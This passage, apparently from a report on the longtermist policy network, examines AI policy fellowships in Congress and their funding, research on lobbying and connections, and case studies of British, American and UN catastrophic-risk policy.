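| Programme | Participants | What they do |
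| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon | Technical specialists, often new to policy | Work in agencies, Congress or think tanks for 6 to 12 months, with a possible second term |
| TechCongress | Technologists | Work in Congress for about a year |
| Talos, Brussels | People starting careers in European AI policy | Train, then work for some months, mostly at think tanks and other non-profits |
| GovAI seasonal fellowship, Washington | People moving into AI policy | Spend three months on a research project with a supervisor |
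| GovAI US AI Policy Program | Staff of Congress, agencies and think tanks | Study part-time while keeping their jobs |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Mid-career congressional and administration staff | Study AI policy in a conservative programme |

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2026) reports that 13 people joined its Washington fellowship in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026. These fellows do research rather than staff work, and GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes projects under expert guidance. They leave with a piece of writing and contacts but still have to find a job. GovAI's part-time course reaches people who already have jobs, and three cohorts had graduated by November 2026.

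The Foundation for American Innovation is a right-leaning Washington think tank. Its director of AI policy, Samuel Hammond, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that technical talent is scarce in government, "especially on the right". The foundation co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and visits to AI companies in San Francisco. An office that distrusts effective altruism may accept the foundation's training more readily than a Horizon fellow, although the foundation has hosted Horizon fellows.

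Training existing staff costs less than paying a full salary, and it avoids the question of whose interests an outside employee serves. But it doesn't add staff time, so an aide who handles health, agriculture and AI will still handle all three after the course.

The American model is harder to use in Brussels. The European Commission runs its own traineeships and borrows experts mostly from national governments, so a private programme can't easily place its own employees there. A Talos fellow is therefore more likely to influence EU law from a think tank, at least until she gets a job at an EU institution.

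### Why Congress accepts outside staff

A member of the House may employ only 18 permanent staff, some of whom work in the home district on constituents' problems. Few offices can spare one to work only on AI. Hammond says aides come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI but has given them no further direction. In June 2026, the same aides received a draft of the Great American AI Act, a bill of nearly 270 pages on the most advanced AI models.

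Congress once had its own technical staff in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office was overseen by a board with equal numbers from both parties, and it wrote some 750 reports on subjects that committees chose. These included acid rain and the accuracy of polygraph tests (Moran 2026, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*). House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed the office in 1995 as part of a campaign for smaller government.

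It cost $22 million a year at the end, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a modern version would need closer to $100 million. That is a tiny share of the federal budget, and Congress could approve it at any time. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that voters tend to assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

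The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a technology assessment team in 2019 that has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls the team better than nothing. It can write careful reports for committees, but its staff aren't on hand in a senator's office to explain an amendment an hour before a vote.

When a congressional office lacks technical expertise, technology companies are ready to supply it. Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, across all issues. Moran reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 in all. A company's lobbyist may understand chips or AI models very well, but an aide with no technical training can't easily tell what the lobbyist has left out. A fellow who can spot such omissions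 is useful to the office even if she never proposes a policy.

Haas's account of expert influence therefore fits fellowships fairly well, since uncertain officials turn to people who can explain the problem. Fellows also learn things that outside experts often miss. Victoria Houed joined TechCongress hoping to work on consumer protection but ended up in the House Speaker's office. She told Roll Call that leadership posts, committee seats and length of service mattered more than good ideas. Lars Erik Schonander, who had briefed congressional staff for the Foundation for American Innovation before his fellowship, said it had felt odd to recommend policy without having worked in Congress.

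Kosar broadly welcomes the fellowships, but asks why Congress depends on private money for staff it could hire itself. Privately funded fellows may weaken the case for public funding, because they relieve the worst of the staff shortage. Donors also partly decide which subjects the fellows specialize in, so a committee that needs an expert on water pipes will find fewer donor-funded candidates than one that needs an expert on AI.

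### What connections are worth

Fellows learn about policy and get to know politicians and their staff. Economists have studied paid lobbyists, many of whom used to work in Congress, to try to separate the value of policy knowledge from the value of connections.

Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, used disclosure reports from 1998 to 2008 to track how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. The lobbyist kept her skills and knowledge of procedure, and lost only her connection in the Senate. If clients had been paying for her skills alone, her revenue should have stayed about the same.

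The lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% on average, or roughly $180,000 a year. It hadn't been declining beforehand, and the drop was immediate and lasting. Lobbyists lost more if the senator they had worked for had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. The estimated loss was smaller and less certain for those who had worked for members of the House.

Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2014) asked a related question in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* They used federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2008, and treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign. They then tracked which issues connected lobbyists worked on when politicians changed committees. If a senator moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a lobbyist who sells knowledge of health policy should stay with health, while one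 who sells access to the senator should start lobbying on defence.

Lobbyists tended to follow the politician. But politicians also listened to a group of specialists from the opposite party, so expertise mattered too. Connections brought a more consistent pay premium than expertise did.

Neither study measured effects on policy. A client may pay for a meeting that changes nothing, and a fellow may change a bill without anyone paying extra for her time, so the studies don't show that a fellow's contacts give her 24% more influence. Fellows also differ from the lobbyists in these studies. Most join an office for a year, often with no earlier political ties, and the office wants them for their technical knowledge. They probably resemble the specialists in Bertrand's study more than its typical lobbyist.

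The results apply better to alumni who leave for a think tank or an advocacy group and then ask their old office for something. An alumna whose former senator still sits on the right committee can probably get a meeting that a stranger couldn't. The first study also suggests that the network could easily lose this advantage. A programme that placed ten fellows with ten senators would lose some of its access at every election, even if all ten fellows stayed in Washington. Contacts among career officials and committee staff may last longer, though committee staff can also lose their jobs when party control changes.

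Bertrand's result applies less well to Horizon's fellows. Horizon recruits people for their interest in a technology and trains them in related policy, so they have less reason than a lobbyist to switch from AI to farming when a senator does.

### Politico's reporting in 2023

In October 2023, the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon described a network of AI staff whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised his findings for *Fortune*. More than a dozen fellows were working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was then leading an inquiry into AI regulation, and his three main allies on it, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who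 came directly from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

Politico documented who paid the fellows and where they worked. The claim that they steered Washington towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now was harder to prove. Critics told Politico the arrangement was a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was placing staff in Congress who might write the rules for their own field.

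Horizon doesn't fit Stretton's description exactly. It says it accepts no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of donors. But its first funder, Open Philanthropy, had close ties to the AI industry. Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* noted. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board and is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. A senator's office would reasonably want to know about these ties, though they don't prove that anyone wanted to help those companies.

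Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Horizon's founders were consultants to Open Philanthropy when they started the fellowship, until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows themselves. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* reports that he denied that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

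Horizon has since answered similar charges, telling the Washington Examiner (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*) that it takes no policy positions, that it doesn't select fellows by ideology, and that host organisations alone decide what fellows work on. It added that its fellows and donors hold a wide range of political views.

In December 2023, Politico reported a more direct case, in which companies that the Senate was considering whether to regulate had helped pay for AI fellows there through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The companies included Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

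### Whose agenda fellows advance

The law allows these arrangements but doesn't settle whether they create a conflict of interest. Lazzaro traces them to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, under which a non-profit can pay people who work in government. House rules also bar offices from giving a fellow duties that benefit the sponsoring organisation, apart from what the fellow learns. Horizon takes no position on bills, so a fellow who works on AI policy doesn't obviously benefit Horizon. But critics worry about Horizon's donors, who do have views on AI and whom the rule barely covers.

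It is unclear from tax filings exactly how much Horizon depends on its first funder. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles the filings, shows $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages funds for many wealthy donors and has handled some of Open Philanthropy's grants. If all of that money also came from Moskovitz and Tuna, their share would be 61%, though they would be the largest known source either way.

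There is no public evidence that a funder has instructed a fellow. The host office gives the orders, reads the memos and decides whether to offer a job, so a fellow who promoted a donor's position against her senator's wishes would probably lose her place. The office's control is incomplete, however, because it takes a fellow to make up for its own lack of expertise and so has difficulty noticing which options she has left out.

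Little has been published about what fellows worked on. The Washington Examiner found two profiles on Horizon's website that mention export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls. One fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, at the Commerce Department's export control bureau, had studied whether the controls could reduce risks from AI and biology combined. Both received offers to stay in government.

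Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, also hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers the most advanced chips before foreign buyers. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Even if the fellow wrote the whole bill, Banks may have found someone able to draft what he already wanted. National security hawks supported export controls for their own reasons, so these cases don't show how much influence came from a donor and how much from the host. The two profiles are also a small sample, and the newspaper picked them because they fitted its story.

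Other evidence suggests that Horizon's fellows do not follow a single position and that the programme does not select them to promote one. By the newspaper's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

Donors have much more influence over which subjects get staff. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that most of Horizon's early fellows had backgrounds in AI and biotechnology, the two fields that longtermists worry about most, and only one worked on space. Even if no one tells the fellow what to think, an office with a free AI specialist will probably hold more meetings and draft more amendments on AI, and spend less time on other subjects. People who regard AI as a neglected danger will welcome this, but those who think Congress should spend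 the time on wages or housing have a fair complaint.

Recruitment and career incentives could also bias fellows' advice. A notice on the Effective Altruism Forum attracts effective altruists, even if Horizon doesn't ask applicants about ideology. Many of the think tanks that might later hire fellows depend on the same funders, so fellows, like grantees, have some reason not to annoy those funders.

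A better test would compare offices that took a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Offices that ask for an AI fellow already care about AI, so comparing them with the rest of Congress would mislead. If fellows advance a donor's agenda, the offices that took one should move towards the donor's positions in their bills and votes. If fellows only add expertise, those offices should do more work on AI without moving in any one direction. The result would be uncertain because the number of offices is small. Horizon could help by publishing which offices competed for each fellow. It could also name the original donors behind its grants, with their consent, so that offices know who is paying for their fellows.

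## How research becomes government policy

Somebody has to write an amendment before a fellow in a Senate office can explain it, and much of the network's research never reaches that stage. When a finding does become policy, several people have usually worked on it in turn, and the researchers who began the work have often moved on to another subject by then.

### From a finding to an official act

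Suppose researchers discover that some companies make DNA to order without checking whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous virus. They first need to find a government office already responsible for the problem. Most agencies deal with particular hazards, as *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* points out, so no agency is responsible for global catastrophic risk in general. A biosecurity unit already has to deal with the misuse of DNA, and its head will take the blame if something goes wrong.

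The office then needs text it can use, such as a draft rule that names the companies it covers, the list of sequences they must check against, the inspector and the cost. An official can do much more with this than with a finding that checks are inadequate. The philosopher Toby Ord took this approach in his evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into risk planning. His *Written evidence (RSK0033)* proposed eight Risk Ownership Units inside government departments, each with two to six civil servants, for a total of 16 to 48 posts.

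The next step is to brief officials. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, is a guide for researchers based on six cases from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It recommends that anyone advising the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates British government, use a script rather than improvise. It also advises researchers to involve officials before publishing, because officials can help design the research. Their help makes the results more useful, but it also gives the Cabinet Office some say over what the researchers look for.

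Officials can rarely adopt a new rule on their own authority. They need a minister to approve it or, in the United States, a member of Congress to sponsor a bill, preferably with a cosponsor from the other party.

Even a well-drafted proposal with a sponsor may wait for years. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely independent streams: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work on, and political events such as elections and changes in public mood. A policy window opens when the three come together, and it soon closes. Some windows open predictably, as when a law is due for renewal, while others follow a disaster. Specialists seldom have time to work out a good proposal once a window is open, so they keep one ready and attach it to whatever problem has caught the government's attention.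 A laboratory leak, for example, might open a window for rules on DNA orders even if the leak did not involve ordered DNA.

An official act often only instructs another body to do the work. For example, a law may tell a department to write a screening rule, and the department then needs staff, money and a deadline. If nobody checks on its progress, officials tend to prioritize other work that is being monitored.

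### Who does the work, and where proposals fail

In the DNA example, a research institute would supply the finding and a think tank would turn it into a draft rule. A fellow or sympathetic official could warn the think tank that a bill was about to reopen, or that a phrase would offend another department. Company staff know what screening costs, though their employers may have reasons to exaggerate it. An advocacy group can find sponsors for the bill and keep asking questions after the vote. Funders have to pay for this work through years without visible results.

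Many ideas never become concrete policy proposals. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Nuño Sempere observed that longtermists were unsure which policies to push for and had no ambitious agenda that a friendly group in Parliament could adopt. Other ideas lose out to more immediate problems. The charts that governments use to rank risks make this worse, because they can hide how much larger a global catastrophe would be than an ordinary disaster.

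Proposals can also fail after a public promise, as one in Scotland seems to have done. In 2020 the Scottish National Party's conference backed a law to protect future generations. The party's manifesto included a version of it under the title "Wellbeing and Sustainable Development", which other charities preferred, and the government later planned to appoint a Future Generations Commissioner. Respondents to the government's 2023 consultation were divided over whether Scotland needed a commissioner. By December 2025 Scotland still had no such law, and an individual member's bill had little chance of passing before the 2026 election.

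### Insiders and campaigners

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in Geneva, works mainly with diplomats and United Nations officials. When it launched in 2021, its staff argued that longtermists should generally prefer an insider strategy. They said that officials will listen to a new organisation only after it has been around for a while, and that the details of a good proposal depend on how an institution works, which outsiders can learn only through close contact. They cited research linking advocates' success to their connections and knowledge of institutions rather than to their budgets.

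They thought public pressure opened "windows of implementation" rather than windows of opportunity. When pressure mounts, politicians want to show that they are trying, and they often adopt whatever looks best at that moment. Pressure therefore helps if a proposal is already finished and needs only a final push. If there isn't one, the government may choose something worse, and campaigners can't easily calm the public once they have roused it.

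One objection is that campaigns can also create policy windows. Voters who care about climate change have given politicians a reason to act on it, and marches helped to put civil rights on the American agenda. In an area closer to the network's own subjects, research on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, gave the disarmament movement new arguments and gravely worried many people who had never heard of the danger. International civil servants have no voters, as the institute pointed out, but they take instructions from delegates, many of whom represent governments that do have voters.

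An insider strategy is also slow. The Simon Institute expected most of its own influence to come five to twenty years after its launch, which is too late for someone who thinks governments will settle the main rules on a technology within three years. The institute accepted that a group with only one chance might as well try a public campaign.

The disagreement is partly about different kinds of proposal. Officials can change a method of risk assessment without much public attention, and a campaign might only make them defensive. But an industry will lobby against a rule that costs it money, and a minister may need public support to resist. The institute's warning seems right for proposals that are still vague, but it doesn't show that insiders can always create the opportunity for a policy change by themselves.

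### Risk assessment in Britain

The British government keeps a confidential National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it called the National Risk Register. Departments use the assessment to decide which emergencies to prepare for, so they may not prepare for a danger that it leaves out.

The all-party parliamentary group for future generations tried to change how the government assessed risks. An all-party group is an informal club of MPs and peers who share an interest. It has no formal powers or funding, so charities and companies often pay for its staff. Students at Cambridge set up this group in 2017 with help from the Cambridge centre. In *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021*, two of the group's staff, Brian and Hilton (2021), put its costs at £63,500 for the thirteen months to June 2021, which paid for fewer than two full-time posts. By then the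 group had 108 members from all the main parties.

In 2020 Sam Hilton, with help from his colleague Caroline Baylon, wrote a paper on what COVID-19 had revealed about British risk management. They used evidence from current and former civil servants, and a Conservative MP and a Labour MP each wrote a foreword. On the group's account, events then went as follows:

- November 2020: Cabinet Office staff told the group by email that they would review the method behind the national risk assessment.
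- February 2021: The group launched the paper at an online event.
- March 2021: The government promised to "review our approach to risk assessment" in the Integrated Review, its published plan for security, defence, development and foreign policy.
- The same day: Hilton received a letter from a senior national security official, David Quarrey, thanking him for his contribution to the Integrated Review.

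The promise is on the public record, but the email and the letter come from the group's account. The launch event can't have caused the promise, because the email came three months earlier, though officials may have seen the paper before then. The letter confirms that Hilton contributed something, but the government could have thanked him for advice it was going to follow anyway. Hilton later wrote that it was hard to know how much difference he had made, but that he couldn't find much evidence of others asking for the same thing.

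Brian and Hilton claimed 85% of the attribution for the change, meaning the group's share of all the useful work that outsiders had done to bring it about. They also gave a counterfactual figure of 67%, the chance that the change would not have happened without them. Attribution adds up to 100% across all the organisations involved, but counterfactual figures can add up to far more. If ten organisations each take a step that the change requires, all ten can truthfully claim a counterfactual figure of 100%, and a funder who added up these claims would count one policy ten times.

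Before they wrote the paper, the staff would have put the chance of a review happening anyway at under 10%. They later raised it to about a third, which gives the 67% figure, because success came so easily that they began to suspect the government had been planning a review.

Hilton returned to these estimates in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025). He cut the group's attribution for the risk work to 50%, because the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and others had worked to get the recommendations adopted. He lowered the importance of the change from high to medium, but left the counterfactual figure at 67%. It isn't obvious why he kept that figure, since organisations that could do the follow-up might also have won the promise without the group.

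His review lists what had changed by December 2025:

| Area | What changed | What did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | The government looks at some risks over five years instead of two, and relies less on "reasonable worst-case" scenarios | The public register still leaves out supervolcanoes and AI risk |
| Accountability | The Cabinet Office has a Head of Resilience, and guidance on checking risk management is better | The post has no statutory powers, and Hilton saw no sign of the outside challenge promised in 2023 |
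| Resilience | There is a national framework, and local forums have improved | There has been no major push to prepare households |
| Spending | Nothing that is publicly visible | The rules do no more than before to support spending on long-term resilience |

Some of this work is secret, so the table may miss improvements. The government also has other ways to cover a danger that the register omits. For example, AI appears in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which deals with slower, long-term threats.

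The pandemic is an obvious rival explanation for these changes. It cost the government an estimated £376 billion, and a public inquiry examined why the country had been so badly prepared. When the UK Government reported on its response to the inquiry, it cited the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, the updated risk register and a Resilience Action Plan, among other documents, as evidence of its determination to do better. The network probably affected the details of the reform more than the decision to reform.

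Network members also helped create one of their own openings. The parliamentary group supported Lord Rees, an astronomer who co-founded the Cambridge centre, when he called for a special House of Lords inquiry into risk planning, which the Lords agreed to in April 2020. Ord and Hilton gave evidence to the inquiry, and the government responded positively to many of its recommendations. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs work this way, but because the network helped bring about the inquiry, a citation in the inquiry's report is not fully independent evidence of the network's influence.

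The group also spent about a quarter of its staff time on a public campaign for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, run with *The Big Issue*, a magazine sold by homeless people. In one week, 66 MPs met the campaign's youth ambassadors, and a report for the campaign got 266 pieces of media coverage. The bill did not become law. The risk paper took half as much staff time and was followed by a change in policy. This fits the Simon Institute's view, although the bill proposed much more than the paper did, and the government had already refused to support an earlier draft.

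Two outside reviews judged the group favourably. Sempere thought that it cost very little and that its network-building was promising, and he valued its head start of more than two years in learning how Parliament works. He worried most that it might discourage somebody more capable from starting a similar group. He warned that his review was shallow and might contain errors.

Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* recommended the group to donors based on its record of success. It lists 32 parliamentarians, as well as civil servants, as having attended the launch of the risk paper. The group's own detailed count gives 23 parliamentarians and nine officials and staff, or 32 people in total. The mistake is small, but it suggests that Founders Pledge accepted the group's summary without checking it.

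The group was also fragile. It lost its registration in March 2024, after its only staff member had to leave for a family emergency, and didn't hold events again until November 2025. Its inquiry into long-term policymaking, for which it had interviewed former ministers and a Nobel laureate, was still unpublished at the end of 2025. The work on risk assessment continued because other organisations had taken it over.

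### The 2023 Biological Security Strategy

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, formerly Alpenglow, did much of that follow-up. It works on AI, biosecurity and government risk management, and is based in Whitehall, close to the ministries it advises. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* records a grant of £4 million over three years, with up to £3 million more to match other donations. The grant is a much steadier income than the parliamentary group ever had.

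The government published a new Biological Security Strategy on 12 June 2023. It aimed to make the country resilient to a spectrum of biological threats by 2030, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The centre had answered the Cabinet Office's public call for evidence and then joined a series of discussions with the team responsible. Within days its staff and several colleagues, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK Government’s refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, listed the commitments that matched their organisations' earlier advice. They included:

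- a lead minister and a senior official in charge of biosecurity, with an outside advisory board to check their work
- a surveillance network that would eventually read all the genetic material in a sample, and so might detect unknown germs
- a Biosecurity Leadership Council, through which the government could consult industry and universities
- regular exercises, and a plan for carrying out the strategy.

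Almost any adviser would have recommended better surveillance and more exercises after COVID-19, so those matches are weak evidence of the centre's influence. The outside advisory board is stronger evidence because it completes a system of "three lines of defence" that the centre had proposed in its 2021 report, *Future Proof*. Departments manage their own risks, a central body oversees them, and outsiders audit the whole system. But Ord himself described this system as standard good practice in industry, so officials could have found it elsewhere.

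Similar names can also make a proposal seem more influential than it was. *Future Proof* called for a National Centre for Biosecurity that would prepare for every kind of biological threat, and the Future of Humanity Institute publicised the idea when it came out. By 2026 the government had announced over £1.83 billion for a Network of National Biosecurity Centres. Most of that money goes to Weybridge and Porton Down, where the government already had large laboratories, so the network may owe little to the think tank's proposal.

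Outsiders have described the centre's role in stronger terms than the centre did. Rose and colleagues wrote that they had the opportunity to contribute to the strategy. Founders Pledge told donors in *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* that the strategy had "relied on CLTR's expertise and network". It also credited the centre with helping to extend the time horizon of the national risk assessment, which the parliamentary group had also sought. Founders Pledge is not neutral, because it has funded the centre, according to its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. Evaluators could get stronger evidence by asking the officials who drafted the strategy which submissions they used, and keeping the answers confidential from the centre and its donors.

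Rose and colleagues welcomed the strategy but had criticisms. The government said it was spending £1.5 billion a year to support it, and they questioned whether any of this was new money. They asked for measurable targets by September 2023 and suggested that ministers formally commit to exploring regulation of companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it.

The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* called the strategy world-leading but found that its implementation had fallen behind expectations in the first year. Labour came to power in the July 2024 general election and could have dropped the previous government's strategy, but in October the minister Pat McFadden told Parliament that the new government had adopted it (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2024).

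Progress has since picked up. According to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy: Implementation Report* (2026), 14 departments and agencies now use the Biothreats Radar, a tool that combines outbreak data. Officials relied on it during the hantavirus outbreak of 2026. The government also held its largest ever pandemic exercise, and it expects to meet all its medium-term commitments by 2028. The report is the government's assessment of its own work, but King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy* also describes the strategy as going into operation "at some pace", while stressing that its success depends on partnerships with industry and other countries.

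### The American law of 2022

In the United States, senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill in 2022 to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk. The sponsors attached a revised version, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress passed that December. Small measures often become law this way because few members will vote against the whole defence bill to block them. Because Congress passes the defence bill every year, the sponsors had a predictable opportunity and didn't have to wait for a new catastrophe.

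The Act required the Department of Homeland Security and its disaster agency, FEMA, to assess the risk of global catastrophes over the next thirty years, report within a year, and repeat the assessment every ten years. They also had to add a strategy for protecting civilians to the federal government's emergency plans and test it in an exercise. This second duty matters more for safety because an assessment protects people only if someone acts on it.

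The think tank RAND published the assessment in 2024, later than the Act's deadline. Its researchers covered six dangers:

- artificial intelligence
- asteroid and comet impacts
- sudden and severe changes in the climate
- nuclear war
- severe pandemics, natural or engineered
- supervolcanoes.

They concluded that governments should include such dangers in their risk assessments and that preparation requires international cooperation. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* calls the law an important step and suggests that advocates elsewhere show the assessment to their governments. A London think tank could use the assessment this way, because Britain's public register still left out two of the six dangers at the end of 2025.

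These documents establish that two senators sponsored the bill, that it became law and that it led to an assessment, but not who gave the senators the idea. RAND was a natural choice to do the assessment because it had been running a research centre for the Department of Homeland Security for years before Jason Matheny arrived. Matheny, RAND's president since 2022, worked across much of the network earlier in his career, but that doesn't show that the network created the job and then gave it to one of its own.

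The advocacy group Global Shield took up the subject after the Act had passed, and has urged the US government to carry out the law in full. Hilton thought policy work requires this kind of follow-up, because a government's commitment doesn't guarantee change. Global Shield wants planning to cover all catastrophes together. This has a practical advantage, since food stores and backup communications are useful after a nuclear war, an eruption or a pandemic. But the government is organised by hazard, so the work is spread across several offices, and no single office has a strong reason to take the lead.

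Global Shield's effect up to 2026 is hard to isolate. If FEMA produces the strategy for protecting civilians, it may be responding to advocates or just obeying the Act, perhaps late. The group could make a better case for its influence where it wins something the Act doesn't require, such as new funding or a similar law in another country.

### The United Nations declaration of 2024

In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published the programme *Our Common Agenda*. It discussed existential risk by name and proposed a Declaration on Future Generations, a special envoy to speak for them, and a report on global risks every five years. Jamaica and the Netherlands led negotiations on the declaration, which member states adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future.

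The declaration commits governments to consider the interests of people not yet born and to make more use of foresight in planning. It isn't legally binding, though governments agreed to meet in 2028 to review their progress. The pact also mentions existential risks, but much of it is still at the planning stage.

The Simon Institute worked on these negotiations, as did many other organisations. It is very unlikely to have put the declaration on the agenda, because the institute was only a few months old when Guterres proposed the declaration. The idea was much older than longtermism. In 1997 the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, adopted a declaration on the responsibilities of present generations towards future ones. The British parliamentary group wanted the declaration and had spoken to the UN before *Our Common Agenda* appeared, but its staff rated their own influence as "negligible".

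The institute is more likely to have affected wording, or to have helped small delegations that lacked specialists. Rios Rojas and colleagues describe how academics did something similar at the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The academics identified a weakness in the negotiations, asked someone who knew the process what was realistic, and held a workshop for the parties. Each participant spoke for five minutes, under a rule that nobody outside would learn who had said what. The organisers then wrote up the discussion in several versions for different readers and submitted a report to the convention. Work like this can influence a negotiation, but because it is confidential, there is little evidence of who had that influence.

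Successive drafts of the declaration could provide evidence of the institute's influence. If an unusual phrase from one of its submissions first appeared in the next draft, the institute could reasonably claim credit for it, especially if no other group had suggested the same words. Without such a comparison, the institute's presence at the talks shows only that it took part.

### How far the cases can be trusted

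In all three places, the successful proposals were mainly for governments to study, plan or report. Such measures cost little and meet little opposition, which helps to explain why small groups could get them adopted. Each was also part of existing government work, such as a security review, a defence bill or a UN summit. The British strategy went furthest beyond studies and plans, but the pandemic had already given the government a reason to spend.

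The same methods may not work for a rule that costs companies money or limits the armed forces. The cases are also a selection of successes. If governments took up three of the network's fifty similar proposals, for example, the officials involved may have wanted those three already. The parliamentary group is unusual in having published its failures, and it met only 59% of its own targets. Think tanks could publish a dated list of all their proposals and have someone outside the network check it after five years. They would then have to count the proposals that nobody adopted and those that governments adopted without their help.

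None of the three cases yet shows that the chance of a catastrophe has fallen. British officials have used the Biothreats Radar in a real outbreak, which is more use than most planning documents get, but a hantavirus outbreak is a much easier test than an engineered pandemic.

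## How members share judgements and decide together

The groups in a longtermist network make most of their decisions alone but often share the consequences. If one think tank publishes a careless report on pandemics, officials may be slower to read another group's. If two groups ask the same minister to do different things, she can easily do neither. Members therefore put effort into finding out what the others think and plan to do.

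### How members keep in touch

Members share judgements most openly on public forums such as LessWrong, which hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, and the Effective Altruism Forum. Both carry draft research, criticism and job notices, and anyone can reply. In one post, de Neufville invited people at any stage of their careers to contact the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group. The institute couldn't pay them, but it offered advice and was willing to suggest people from its network to other organisations that were hiring.

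Forums also filter what their readers see. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of discussion on LessWrong, moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, and users then vote posts up or down. Votes from users with more "karma", the points earned from other people's votes, count for more. This saves readers a lot of time. But karma partly measures how well someone's earlier posts pleased the same readers, so a user who earned hers with essays on ethics may have too much influence over a debate about computer chips.

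*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) surveys research on how social contacts shape belief. In one common model, people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts. The group's final opinion leans towards the starting views of its best-connected members, and two experiments with people found the same pattern. This improves the group's judgement if the best-connected members are also the most reliable. If everyone is equally reliable, the group does better when everyone has the same number of contacts.

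Some subjects, such as a failing grantee or a minister's private doubts, are unsuitable for a public forum. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, has therefore hosted invitation-only meetings for the leaders of organisations. People can speak more frankly there, but outsiders don't hear the discussion and so can't correct mistakes in it.

Members also send each other drafts before publication. A colleague at another think tank may spot an error, and a former official may know that the department is about to announce something similar. The reviewers are usually people the author already knows, so they may miss an assumption they share with the author.

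The division of labour is mostly informal. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience continued the work on British risk assessment when the parliamentary group could not, and Global Shield began working on the 2022 American law after Congress passed it. Sabatier and Weible would call this weak coordination. The arrangement works badly when two groups each assume the other is covering a subject.

### A forum for unofficial diplomacy

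The Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks is a twice-yearly forum for keeping track of parallel unofficial dialogues between rival powers. Founders Pledge paid to set it up, and the US National Academies host it in Washington through their Committee on International Security and Arms Control.

Founders Pledge's *The National Academies' Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* lists several dialogues that the organization and its members had already funded. One covers AI safety, another the use of AI in weapons systems, and a third nuclear strategy between the United States and China. Some dialogues overlapped so much that leading Chinese AI experts received several invitations to discuss similar topics.

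Each meeting of the Conclave brings together the main funders, officials from bodies such as the State Department and the National Security Council, and the organisers of American dialogues with China, Russia and India. The organisers report what they have learned and compare plans. Participants in many dialogues may not reveal who said what, so the organisers have to pass on the substance without the names.

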